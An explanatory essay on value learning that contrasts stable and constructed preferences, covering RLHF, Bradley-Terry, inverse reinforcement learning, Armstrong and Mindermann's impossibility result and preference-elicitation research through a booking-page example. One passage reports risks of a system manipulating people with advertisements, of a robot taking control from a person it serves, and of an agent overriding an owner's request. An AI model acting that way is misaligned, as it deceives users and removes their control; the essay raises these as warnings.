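# Preferences that form only after people see outcomes, and what value learning should infer

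## How machines learn what people want, and when people can tell them

Value learning is the part of AI research that tries to infer what people want or value from their choices, ratings, words or behaviour, so that an AI system can act on it. It is needed because nobody can define a helpful reply or a good web page in a form that a computer could maximise. But people can usually pick the better of two replies even if they could not say what makes a reply good. This ability to judge what they could not produce is a large part of why learning from human judgements works, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the best-known method.

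People often don't know what they want until they see a draft, a product or a result, and a good deal of behavioural research suggests that they form many of their preferences only when asked. A system trained on their answers will therefore learn about how they were asked as well as what they prefer. Researchers disagree about what it should infer instead.

A preference is one person's ranking of one option over another, such as the stairs over the lift or one paragraph over another. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this ranking may stand for a disposition to choose, a feeling of liking or an all-things-considered judgement, and that in every case it leaves out the person's reasons.

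Values are the more general and lasting concerns that a person's preferences serve, or ought to serve, such as health, honesty or security. Somebody who values health may usually take the stairs but take the lift when their knee is sore, with no change in values. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) sort what people want into four layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to values, and stress that the layers can conflict at the same moment. (Reinforcement-learning researchers also use "value" differently, to mean a numerical estimate of future reward.) Elicitation is any procedure that gets a person to express a preference, whether by a question, a choice, a price or a rating.

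### Scores from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became famous with ChatGPT. Engineers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They show people pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model to these answers, which is a learned function that gives each response a number, higher for responses that people will probably prefer. The language model produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert notes that RLHF is now one stage among several, and that developers also train models on example answers and on tasks with checkable results. They use RLHF for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

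The step from "which is better?" to a number rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and that Zermelo had used in 1929 to estimate playing strength. Give each option a number u, its utility. The chance that a person picks A over B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

Suppose reply A has a utility of 2.0 and reply B a utility of 0.9. The difference is 1.1, exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and 1/1.33 is about 0.75, so the formula gives A a 75% chance of being preferred. Equal utilities give each reply a 50% chance, and a difference of 3 gives the better one about 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference, so utilities of 12.0 and 10.9 would give the same result as 2.0 and 0.9. Comparisons can therefore determine the utilities only up to an added constant, as Fang, Han and colleagues note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026). This means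 a reply can win every comparison and still be poor, if the others were worse.

Nobody observes the utilities, so engineers estimate them from the picks. For each recorded pick, they compute its probability under the current scores. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. In the example, it is about 0.29 if the rater picked A and about 1.39 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average penalty across all the comparisons. Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the picks, but Stanford's *Glossary* of preference-learning terms classes it as the same Bradley-Terry estimate in another form.

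In practice, the picks come from many raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the score learned from pooled picks depends on how the engineers sampled the comparisons and which loss they chose, so it is not a neutral "human preference". Disagreement between people is a separate problem from preferences that form late, which are a problem even with one person.

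### Rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies this function and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that produces the most reward.

To do this, researchers need an assumption about how wants turn into actions. The usual one, which they call Boltzmann rationality, is that people tend towards the better option but make mistakes:

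P(choice) is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the choice)

The number β measures how reliably the person chooses the best option. At zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best one. The researcher can then calculate how probable the observed behaviour would be under each candidate reward function, and keep the candidates that give it a high probability. With two options and β equal to 1, the rule is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. The two methods have the same basic structure, although Lambert observes that researchers mostly treat them as separate fields and that papers on RLHF seldom mention the inverse problem.

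Behaviour alone is weak evidence of what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. This person may value apples more than oranges, but a utility function that awards one point for exactly this sequence of purchases explains the data just as well, and is useless for predicting the next shopping trip. They also cite Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 result that preferring simple explanations is not enough to rule out even the absurd hypothesis that people act to frustrate their own preferences. Inferring what people want from their actions therefore requires assumptions about how people make mistakes.

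In a cooperative version, the human and the machine both try to maximise the human's reward, which the machine does not know at the start and has to learn through interaction as it works. This more modest design suits a person whose wishes are hard to state, but it still assumes that the human has a reward function from the beginning.

### What both methods take for granted

Both methods assume that the utilities exist before the answer, since the formula takes u_A and u_B as given and produces a pick. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, break the assumption into three steps: each person has a preference about the response, the rating task captures it, and aggregation recovers the true signal where raters disagree. Kanwal and Tran find the same idea across much of AI research, which treats preferences as "stable, internally stored, and merely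 revealed through choice". *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) argues that anyone who treats RLHF as a way of gathering information must suppose either that the interface makes no difference or that it is designed well enough to bring out preferences that already exist.

Economists have a formal reason to expect a single set of utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that when a person's preferences meet a few conditions, one utility function represents them all. The conditions include completeness (of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent) and transitivity (a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, says that RLHF relies on this theorem to justify fitting one score, but that essentially none of the conditions hold there, because preferences change while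 people are labelling, depend on framing and can be circular.

The model allows for some inconsistency in people's answers. An annotator who picks A over B three times out of four fits a utility gap of 1.1, with the odd pick counted as noise around a fixed quantity. The formula cannot so easily account for answers that change systematically with how the question is asked. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, a review of two decades of experiments, calls the relevant requirement procedure invariance, which means that equivalent ways of asking should produce the same ranking. Weight meets this requirement, since the same stone comes out heavier whether two stones are compared on a pan balance or weighed separately on a scale. Preferences often fail it, most famously in preference reversals, where people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

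The assumption is roughly right in some cases. Ghafouri and colleagues expect it to hold when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, already have a stable view, and answer through an interface that does not distort that view. Many comparisons between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one probably meet these conditions. But they also found an annotator who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. It is hard to interpret these scores as measurements of a single fixed quantity.

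Slovic's review opens with an analogy about three baseball umpires that Tversky and Thaler published in 1990. One umpire says, "I call them as I see them." Tversky and Thaler liken this to the belief that values exist the way body temperature does, and that people report them as best they can, possibly with bias. Another calls them "as they are", which corresponds to people knowing their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them", which corresponds to people forming a preference as they answer. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. The person builds it from whatever considerations are salient at the time, rather than retrieving it from memory.

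Most value learning assumes that people already have preferences and report them with some error. Its statistical methods suit that assumption, because averaging more answers reduces the error. If people instead form a preference while answering, asking more times in the same way gives a more precise estimate of what that way of asking produces, and it is an open question whether the estimate is useful for anything else. Slovic claims that people construct preferences when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, but not that they construct every preference. People might also want competent help most with these choices.

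### The booking page

Suppose the owner of a dance studio asks an AI agent to build a booking page. The agent describes two designs and asks which she wants. P is a plain page where students see the classes and book a place. W adds a waiting list, so that students who find a class full can queue for a cancellation. She says P. The agent then builds a draft of each. A draft here means any concrete, provisional result that a person can look at and react to. She clicks through both pages and picks W, and the agent puts it online. A month later she says she is glad of it, though she might have said the same of P if she had been using that page instead.

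| Moment | What she has to go on | What she says |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before | A description and her own guess | P over W |
| On a draft | Both pages, tried but not in use | W over P |
| After the outcome | A month with W and none with P | Glad of W |

Her first two answers are foresight judgements because she gives them before she has experienced the outcome and must predict it, although the drafts give her more information to work with. Her remark after a month is a hindsight judgement.

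Because this record contains one pick in each direction, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to it treats her as indifferent between the pages, which she has never been. The probability of seeing both picks is P(A over B) × P(B over A), which is largest, at one quarter, when the utility gap is zero. The calculation leaves out her remark after the month because nobody ran P, so the remark doesn't compare the two pages. Inverse reinforcement learning can use the fact that she kept W for a month, but that is weak evidence that she prefers it, since a busy owner will keep almost any page that functions.

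A better statistical model would help up to a point. Fang and colleagues list the fixed utilities as a limitation of the basic formula. They describe extensions that let utilities change over time or add a term for the circumstances of the comparison, much as sports statisticians allow for home advantage. Given enough answers, such a model could represent an owner who leans towards P when she has seen nothing and towards W when she has seen drafts. But it would not show which leaning the agent should serve, because that depends on why her answers differ. She may have misjudged at first how often her classes fill up, she may have had no view about booking pages until she saw two of them, or the draft of W may simply have looked better.

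There are four main views of what the agent should infer:

1. Her lasting values, such as full classes and few phone calls, stayed the same while her reactions moved, and the agent should infer those values and treat each reaction as fallible evidence about them.
2. She had no settled preference between the pages until the drafts gave her something to react to, so the agent should help her form one and then act on it.
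3. The judgement that counts is the one she makes after living with the result, so the agent should aim at what she will endorse then.
4. Her ranking of P and W is the wrong thing to infer at any of the three moments, and the agent should look to something else, such as her reasons or the standards that people can reasonably expect of an assistant in its role.

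## First view: infer the stable values beneath changing reactions

The first view is easy to turn into an algorithm because it gives the agent a fixed target, the studio owner's lasting values. But it works only if people have stable values beneath their reactions and a learner can infer them from what they say and do.

### Liking something before trying it

Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher at Stanford, was content with how he slept until he tried a new pillow and, to his surprise, loved it. His paper *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* (2007) defends the idea that people have inherent preferences, which are dispositions to like or dislike things they have not yet encountered. On this account, how much somebody will enjoy liquorice or chilli is largely settled before the first taste, and people can even have inherent preferences for products that nobody has invented yet.

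Simonson accepts that context often shapes people's answers, but he thinks researchers have read too much into this. People find it hard to judge an attribute on its own, such as whether a pillow is firm, and much easier to judge whether one pillow is firmer than another. So in experiments they rely on whatever comparison the researcher provides, and their answers change with it. Some of the best-known experiments also used unusual tasks, which may have contributed to the effects. Simonson expects inherent preferences to matter most when few such comparisons are available, and especially when people experience the thing itself. If he is right, people learn more from sleeping on a pillow for a night than from reading "medium" on its label, and the owner's answer after trying two working pages deserves more weight than her answer to a description.

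*The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary by Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift on Simonson's paper, finds support for his view even in the experiments on context. For example, when a shop adds a decoy that is clearly worse than product A but not clearly worse than product B, more people buy A. The decoy can only work on shoppers who see that it is worse than A, so they must already have some preferences, at least about whether more or less of each attribute is better.

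Kivetz and colleagues suggest that people start with dispositions more general than a liking for a particular product. A child who has never eaten chocolate may have a disposition towards sweet things, and so prefer chocolate to broccoli when first tasting both. People who had never seen the motion-sensitive remote of Nintendo's Wii console had no preference about it, but they may well have wanted games that felt lifelike. Similarly, the owner could have no view about waiting lists but a strong one about answering the phone while she teaches. This is easier to believe than that she has a dormant ranking of booking pages, and it fits the first view better, because her values can be stable even if her preferences form late.

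Bettman, Luce and Payne, who had done much of the work on constructed preferences, replied to Simonson in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008). They argue that a preference can be both constructed and stable, just as someone who works out 17 times 24 from scratch each time will keep getting 408. They find the idea of an inherent preference unclear, and would rather study the conditions under which preferences are stable. They also note that context can affect how much people enjoy an experience, as well as how much they expect to enjoy it. If so, people's opinion of a pillow after sleeping on it can still be influenced by the shop where they chose it.

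This last point makes the idea hard to test, as Kivetz and colleagues admit despite their sympathy for it. Seeing the pillow may have activated a dormant preference in Simonson, or something about the shop may have attracted him to it without his noticing. Consistent choices over time don't show that a preference already existed either, since people who always choose in the same context may construct the same preference each time. An owner who only looks at her bookings on her phone, in the last minute before a class, could give very consistent answers that would change if she sat down at a desk.

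### Preferences as something to discover

Economists have a related idea, the discovered preference hypothesis, which describes in more detail how the discovery happens. Charles Plott proposed it in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). As Sugden (2024) summarises it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, each person has coherent preferences, but their decisions don't necessarily show them. On this account, biases can influence what people do when a task is unfamiliar, but with enough experience and enough at stake, they arrive at "considered choices" that reflect their stable underlying preferences.

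A value learner built on this view would give later choices more weight than earlier ones, and choices with consequences more weight than survey answers. Much preference data would then get less weight, because a rater who sees two replies once, and has no use for either, is still at the beginning of Plott's process. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, consider a similar worry about the surveys that governments use to value public goods. People's answers show patterns that seem to contradict standard economic theory, but on one interpretation these patterns are errors in the preferences people state, and the theory still holds.

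The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected in 1996 that Plott kept the rational model wherever it worked and used psychology only to explain the exceptions. He compared this with the study of vision. People use blur as a cue for distance, which helps them judge distances correctly in clear air but makes them overestimate distances in fog. A theory that explained only the illusions would miss that the same cue also produces accurate judgments. By analogy, an account of the owner's mistaken answers that leaves out how she reaches her good ones is probably wrong about both.

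Laboratory evidence also goes against Plott's hypothesis. Sugden reports that he and his colleagues often found the same violations of expected utility theory after participants had repeated, paid experience of a task. This counts against the strong claim that experience uncovers fully coherent preferences, but the first view can rest on the weaker claim that the owner has a few lasting concerns that bear on the choice between P and W. Her preferences about gambles can still be inconsistent.

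### A stable utility plus a model of mistakes

Researchers implement this view starting with the noisy-choice rule from inverse reinforcement learning, which keeps the utility fixed and treats inconsistent choices as random errors. This works well enough if the errors are random, but many human mistakes are systematic, and more data then makes the learner more confident of the wrong answer. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

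Evans and colleagues therefore gave the learner explicit models of two kinds of mistake. The first is false belief. The simulated person chooses what would be best if their beliefs were true, so walking to a closed noodle shop can be evidence that they like noodles. The second is inconsistency over time, which Evans and colleagues model with hyperbolic discounting. The person multiplies the value of anything d days away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply value falls with delay. If k is 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth about 3.23 and $110 in 31 days about 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110. When day 30 comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

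Some people anticipate that temptation will change their choices, and others don't. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small map of places to eat. A naive agent who prefers a vegetarian café takes the shortest route there, passes a donut shop and gives in. A sophisticated agent with the same tastes takes a longer route to avoid the donut shop.

The learner works backwards from choices, as in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, but it considers combinations of utilities, beliefs, steepness of discounting, foresight and noise, and weights each combination by its prior plausibility. In one test, an agent ate at the donut shop twice and reached the café once, by the long route. A model that explains mistakes only as random errors infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise. The fuller model gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café,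 and this probability rises if the researchers assume in advance that very noisy behaviour is less likely.

Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought that the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this is compatible with an even split, but it shows that people don't simply count choices. The study is weaker evidence that the learner infers preferences correctly, because the agent on the map was a drawing with no actual tastes and the researchers could only compare the model's inferences with people's. They list finding a better standard among their priorities for further work.

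### The booking page, explained twice

The same method can be applied to the owner's record. She preferred P when she read a description, preferred W after trying the drafts, and was glad of W after a month. At least two explanations of this record keep her utilities fixed throughout.

Suppose first that she was ill-informed. W is worth 3 more to her than P if her classes often fill up, and 3 less if they rarely do, because then the waiting list is only clutter. When she hears the descriptions, she thinks there is a one in six chance that her classes often fill up, so W seems worse by 2 (one sixth of 3, minus five sixths of 3). She then clicks through the drafts, sees a page that says "class full", remembers how often this happens, and raises her estimate to five in six. Now W seems better by 2. Her classes do often fill up, so W is better for her by 3.

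Now suppose instead that the drafts swayed her. P is better for her by 2, and she judged this correctly from the description. Then the agent happened to make W's draft look nicer, which added 4 to its appeal while she was looking at it. Kivetz and colleagues quote a formula of Tversky and Simonson's that has the same form:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ × g(x, S)

Here v(x) is the lasting value of option x, g(x, S) is what the context S adds to it, and θ is the weight of the context. Choices depend on the total V, and the learner has to work out how much of it is v.

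| | She was ill-informed | The drafts swayed her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better page for her | W, by 3 | P, by 2 |
| How it seemed from the description | P, by 2 | P, by 2 |
| How it seemed on the drafts | W, by 2 | W, by 2 |
| Probability of both picks (β = 1) | 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.78 | 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.78 |

Both explanations fit far better than the basic Bradley-Terry model, which reaches at most one quarter. But they fit equally well and lead to different conclusions about which page she should have. Her remark after a month is compatible with either.

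So the agent's conclusion depends entirely on what it assumed beforehand. If it began by thinking the two explanations equally likely, it still does. It could reasonably keep W, since it would lose 3 by wrongly taking W down and only 2 by wrongly keeping it. But if it began by thinking there was less than a 40% chance that she was ill-informed, it should switch to P by the same calculation, even though she has said and done exactly the same things.

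To separate these two explanations, the agent could tell another owner like her how many classes were full last month, without showing any drafts. If the first owner was ill-informed, the second should move to W, and if only the look of the draft matters, she should stay with P. But even if she moves to W, somebody could say that the figure alarmed her and she overreacted, which is a new way of being swayed. Each experiment rules out particular mistakes, but we can always think of others.

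### Why more behaviour does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this has no end. They assume the learner already knows the person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, so further observation could teach it nothing. The learner has to split this policy into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. A pair is compatible if the planner, given the reward, produces exactly this policy.

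The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function whatever, some planner makes them compatible. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy. It is like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say what they are. Three of the absurd answers are especially easy to write down. In the owner's case they would be:

- She wants nothing at all, and her behaviour is a fixed habit.
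- She wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does at every moment, and gets it wrong every time.

Scientists usually avoid absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation, and find that it doesn't help here. Every compatible pair has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and the three absurd pairs contain hardly anything else. They conjecture that a sensible explanation must be longer, because it also has to include details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what she will pay, and why this effect appears to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their argument for this is informal, but they also show that reversing the signs of both planner and reward gives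 a pair that fits just as well and is about as simple. So even if a learner found the right explanation, neither behaviour nor simplicity would give it a reason to prefer that explanation to its exact opposite.

They illustrate the reversal with poker. Alice has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds the last two tens. If she wants money and goes by the odds, she should match Bob's bet, because he is unlikely to have the tens. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and his confident manner convinces her that he has the tens, she should also match the bet. The two motives are exact opposites in this hand but lead to the same action. Looking inside Alice's head might show whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's manner, and so distinguish the motives, but only if the observer already knew which of her thoughts were about cards.

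The owner may still have stable values, but her behaviour cannot identify them without further assumptions, and making these carelessly is dangerous. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a system can show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the sales that people really like the products. They also describe the opposite risk, that a robot serving an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person. An agent that was sure the drafts had swayed the owner would have a reason to take W down while she was asking it to leave W up.

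### Choosing the assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add normative assumptions, which are claims about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. They point out that people guess each other's motives all the time and often agree, so people must share some of them. The volunteers who discounted the two visits to the donut shop were presumably using an assumption about temptation.

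For the booking page, two modest assumptions would help a lot in inferring what the owner values. The first, which most people would accept, is that a choice made with accurate beliefs about class sizes is better evidence than a choice made without them. The second is that the colours of a draft are no reason to prefer the finished page. This is more doubtful, since an owner may care how her studio looks to students, and an agent that filtered out her reaction to the design would be ignoring something she wants.

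People's assumptions also differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 study in which Slovic and Tversky asked people what the rational choice was in a well-known puzzle about gambles. People disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. A learner that asks people which of their choices were mistakes therefore gets another judgement, which can depend on how it asks.

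Armstrong has since proposed a way to gather better evidence, which he calls one-step hypotheticals. The system estimates how a person would judge a situation if an event, such as a friend's question or an email, made them think about it. The question can be about something they have never considered, such as what rights a surviving tribe of Neanderthals should have. The event must be brief and the first such event within a short period, perhaps a week, so that the system cannot lead the person through a series of questions to a conclusion of its choosing. The system mostly estimates the answers because nobody could ask all the questions. Armstrong's wider research agenda combines many partial judgements of this kind with people's views about their own preferences to build a single utility function.

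The agent might estimate what the owner would say if asked, "When a class is full, would you rather students queued online or rang you?" This gets at her reasons more directly than asking about P and W. Armstrong expects such answers to contradict each other at times, depending on the wording and the moment, and he thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative. But when a reader asked whether the hypotheticals reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice, he answered that they do a bit of both. This means that some of the preferences the agent finds did not exist before the hypothetical.

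In a 2015 email exchange with Sugden, Kahneman suggested letting people decide which of their conflicting answers should count, because they often know which is closer to their "true self". He thought most would pick the answer they gave when they were calm and had time to think. In his best example, people say whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing either a ticket or the same amount of cash. People who considered the lost ticket first often said no, then changed to yes when they considered the lost cash. People who considered the lost cash first said yes and stuck to it, so both groups ended up choosing to buy the ticket.

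The method fails in other cases. When Kahneman showed people that they had answered a question about saving lives differently from the same question about losing them, they were dumbfounded, and neither answer seemed truer to them. These were informal observations, so it is hard to know how common each outcome is. Sugden doubted that people think in terms of true selves as much as Kahneman supposed, or that they always regard the calm self as the true one. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), he and two co-authors had already criticised economists for the same habit of assuming that people have coherent underlying preferences and then judging policies by whether they satisfy them. Kahneman replied that he was happy to do without full coherence, and that some answers could be better than others even if none was perfectly rational.

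### What she would want if she knew more

In a more ambitious version of the first view, the agent should infer what a person would want if they were fully informed and had thought carefully, rather than rely on their actual answers. Some philosophers define value this way, and one proposal for advanced AI would have it act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The waiting list case shows the appeal. If the owner would choose W once she knew how often her classes filled up, then her first answer was a mistake by her own standards, and the agent can say so without imposing anyone else's values.

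Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that this cannot work in general. He had been sympathetic to the idea, but concluded that there is probably no single privileged way to idealise a person. Someone may reflect alone or with friends, read one argument before another, or have certain experiences first, and the values they reach may depend on which they do. To decide which way of reflecting is right, they would need values about how to reflect, and those could also change as they reflect. *Whose expected value?*, an essay on how people who want to do the most good should estimate the effects of their actions, extends the point to beliefs. An ideally informed adviser needs some starting assumptions about what is probable, and choosing those takes reflection as well.

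Suppose the owner is wondering whether to turn her studio into a school for competitive dancers. If she spends the summer at competitions, she may come to see her current classes as a hobby. But if she spends it talking to the retired couples who come on Thursdays, she may come to see those couples as the reason she opened the studio. She could be well informed and calm at the end of either summer. An agent that asked what she would want on reflection would have to choose which summer to assume, and that choice would largely determine the answer.

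Carlsmith's argument is philosophical, and nobody has tested it by putting one person through two such summers. Still, he accepts that people who already value something can make mistakes about how to get it, which is all we need to explain the booking page by a lack of information. He also accepts that people can give the conclusions of some kinds of reflection more authority than others, as long as they recognise that they are choosing to.

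An agent can therefore check for a stable value by changing the order in which it shows the owner things, such as giving the class figures before or after the drafts, or showing P or W first. Kahneman's theatre tickets are a small example of this check. If the owner keeps settling on W, that is decent evidence that W serves something she already cared about, although the different orders may all share the same bias. If she settles on something different each time, there is no hidden answer for the agent to infer. Carlsmith concludes that people in this position cannot keep trying forever to approximate an idealised self, and have to create themselves, often in the here and now.

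## Second view: help people form preferences by reacting to drafts

If the studio owner has no hidden ranking of the two booking pages, an agent that searches for one will only find whatever preference its last question produced. On the second view, the agent should instead show her drafts, tell her what she needs to know and help her reach a preference that she can give reasons for. This will influence her answer, but so does every way of asking, so supporters of this view would rather have the agent influence her openly, by a procedure that she and others can check.

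### From polluted lakes to a building code

An early version of the argument concerned damage to things that nobody buys or sells, such as a lake polluted by a company. A court may still want to know the loss in dollars, so economists ask people how much they would pay to protect or restore what was damaged, a method called contingent valuation. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, objected that people care strongly about such things but have no dollar figure in mind, so they put one together during the survey.

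They cite a 1979 experiment in which two groups rated deaths from 34 causes as multiples of a standard loss to society. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other. If people had dollar values in mind, the second group's multiples should have been 100 times as large, but the two groups gave almost the same ones. A death from alcohol, for example, was rated at 0.91 times the $1,000,000 standard and 0.89 times the $10,000 standard. So people had fairly stable opinions about which deaths were worse, which fits the first view, but the dollar amounts depended almost entirely on the standard.

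Gregory and colleagues concluded that survey designers should stop working like archaeologists, who uncover what is already there, and work like architects, who build a "defensible expression of value". This raises an awkward question about what it would mean for the architect to get it wrong. Researchers normally validate a measurement by comparing it with an independent one, and here there is nothing to compare it with. Gregory and colleagues therefore judge the procedure, by five criteria:

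- It covers all the aspects of the lake that matter to people.
- It doesn't drive people to refuse. In one survey about air quality, 35% gave no figure or said zero, even though they valued the improvement highly on other scales.
- It leaves out considerations that are legally or ethically irrelevant, such as how much people detest the company.
- It leaves the science to experts, so that people only have to judge what they value.
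- It asks the question that the decision depends on. If the polluter has to pay, it makes little sense to ask what residents would pay.

Their own procedure starts with small groups of people who have different interests in the lake, such as environmentalists and local businesses. Analysts ask what each group values and arrange the answers in a tree, from "scenic beauty" at the top to the number of dead fish per acre of beach at the bottom. The groups then score the possible outcomes on each of the lowest items from 0 to 100 and say how much each item matters relative to the others. The analysts check that these answers are consistent. For example, someone who says that A matters twice as much as B, and B four times as much as C, should agree that A matters eight times as much as C. The analysts then add up the weighted scores, convert the total to dollars, and vary the inputs to see which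 ones affect the result.

The paper proposes this method without testing it. The analyst also has the most influence during the checks, because people whose answers conflict have to change one of them with the analyst present. Gregory and colleagues even suggest going back to groups whose totals differ and asking whether they could accept small changes that would bring the totals closer. This could help people or pressure them, and an outsider could tell which only from a record of the procedure.

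Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, called for a "building code", a set of guidelines against the known faults in how people construct preferences. They added that the code should depend on whether the aim is prediction or design. A company predicting which page busy owners will pick should probably test them while they are busy, but an agent designing a page for one owner should give her time to think.

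*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a later attempt to put the code into practice. Participants practise a more deliberate way of thinking on a familiar decision before they apply it to the one that matters. Two oyster habitat managers tried it, and they seemed to avoid the common fault of giving the most important attribute too much weight. This shows that people can follow the procedure, but two managers are too few to show that it works in general.

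### Thinking about features before choosing

This is too much work for a booking page. Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, tested a much quicker method. Before choosing between products, some students read a list of features that such products can have, such as canvas, nylon or rubber for a backpack. The list didn't show which product had which feature. Carlson and Bond expected students to react to each item anyway ("I like nylon") and to rely on these reactions later, which would leave less room for irrelevant influences. In the last of the four studies, students wrote the list themselves.

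| What the researchers varied | What they counted | Without a list | With a list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures of dollar bills or of clouds on the page | Chose the cheaper backpack | 47% or 11% | 7% or 29% |
| Instruction to keep one booking or to cancel one | Preferred the resort with no extremes | 64% or 44% | 64% or 60% |
| Decoy hotel absent or present | Chose the hotel that the decoy flatters | 55% or 79% | 82% or 75% |
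| The same, with students' own lists | Chose the hotel that the decoy flatters | 56% or 76% | 58% or 61% |

The irrelevant change made a difference of about 20 points or more every time without a list, but no statistically significant difference with one. But the list also influenced choices. In the third study, it raised the flattered hotel's share from 55% to 82% when there was no decoy. Chance may explain part of this, since there were fewer than 30 students in each group, and nothing similar happened when students wrote their own lists. This is a reason for the agent to ask the owner what matters to her before suggesting anything. It will probably have to make some suggestions eventually, because people tend to focus on whatever is most prominent and overlook other relevant information, as Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) note from decades of experiments.

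These were quick, imaginary choices by students, but Carlson and Bond also describe a 1980 study by Wright and Kriewall with more at stake. Some high-school students looked through a list of college features, thought about their preferences and made a practice choice before they answered a survey. Their answers predicted where they applied a year later better than the answers of students who had not prepared did.

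Carlson and Bond think their method gets closer to people's true preferences, which fits the first view. But the second view can explain the same results without assuming that true preferences exist. If students formed their preferences on the spot, those who had already thought about nylon and canvas had a better basis for them. On either view, it is better to act on a choice that doesn't depend on clip art.

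### A tree of things to discover

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DISCOVERLLM*, train language models to help people who don't yet know what they want. In their example, someone asks for an essay about a hard lesson and finds the first draft wrong but can't say why. When the assistant asks what tone they would like, they don't know. The next draft is too emotional, and the one after that is too distant. After seeing both, they realise they want an essay that is restrained but still reveals something personal.

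To train a model to do this well, Kim and colleagues need to know what the user has discovered at each point. They cannot see this in a real person, so they simulate one:

1. A language model takes a finished piece of work, such as a story, and lists the requirements that it meets. It makes these more and more general and arranges them in a tree. "Includes an animal" might lead to "includes a pet", which leads to "includes a cat" and "is set indoors".
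2. A second language model plays a user who at first knows only some of the general requirements, and can ask only for things it has discovered.
3. The assistant replies. If it asks about a specific requirement one step below a discovered one, or produces a draft that meets it, the user discovers that requirement. The user cannot discover "a cat" before "a pet". Near misses also count a little, so a few drafts about dogs may help the user realise that it wants something else.
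4. The assistant's reward is the number of new discoveries, minus a penalty of at most 1 for a long reply.

A reply that leads to two discoveries therefore earns between 1 and 2 points, and one that only refines what the user already asked for earns nothing. General questions also tend to earn nothing, because a user who has only decided on "a pet" can't yet answer "what kind of pet?", though they could answer "would you like a cat?"

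Kim and colleagues trained two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and tested them in five-turn conversations about stories, articles and drawings. They scored each model on the share of requirements it helped the user discover, excluding those that every model or no model found. On stories, the best version of Qwen scored 45.2%. The untrained model scored 39.0% when instructed to help users discover what they wanted, and it wrote about 50% more text. Training did not help Llama with articles. Even the best final drafts met fewer than 40% of the specific requirements that at least one model met.

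Before training, Llama and Qwen went wrong in opposite ways. With the instructions, Llama mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and it did worse on drawings than it did without them. Qwen, without instructions, almost always kept revising a single draft, however vague the user's complaints were. The best of the trained versions alternated between offering several options and developing one of them.

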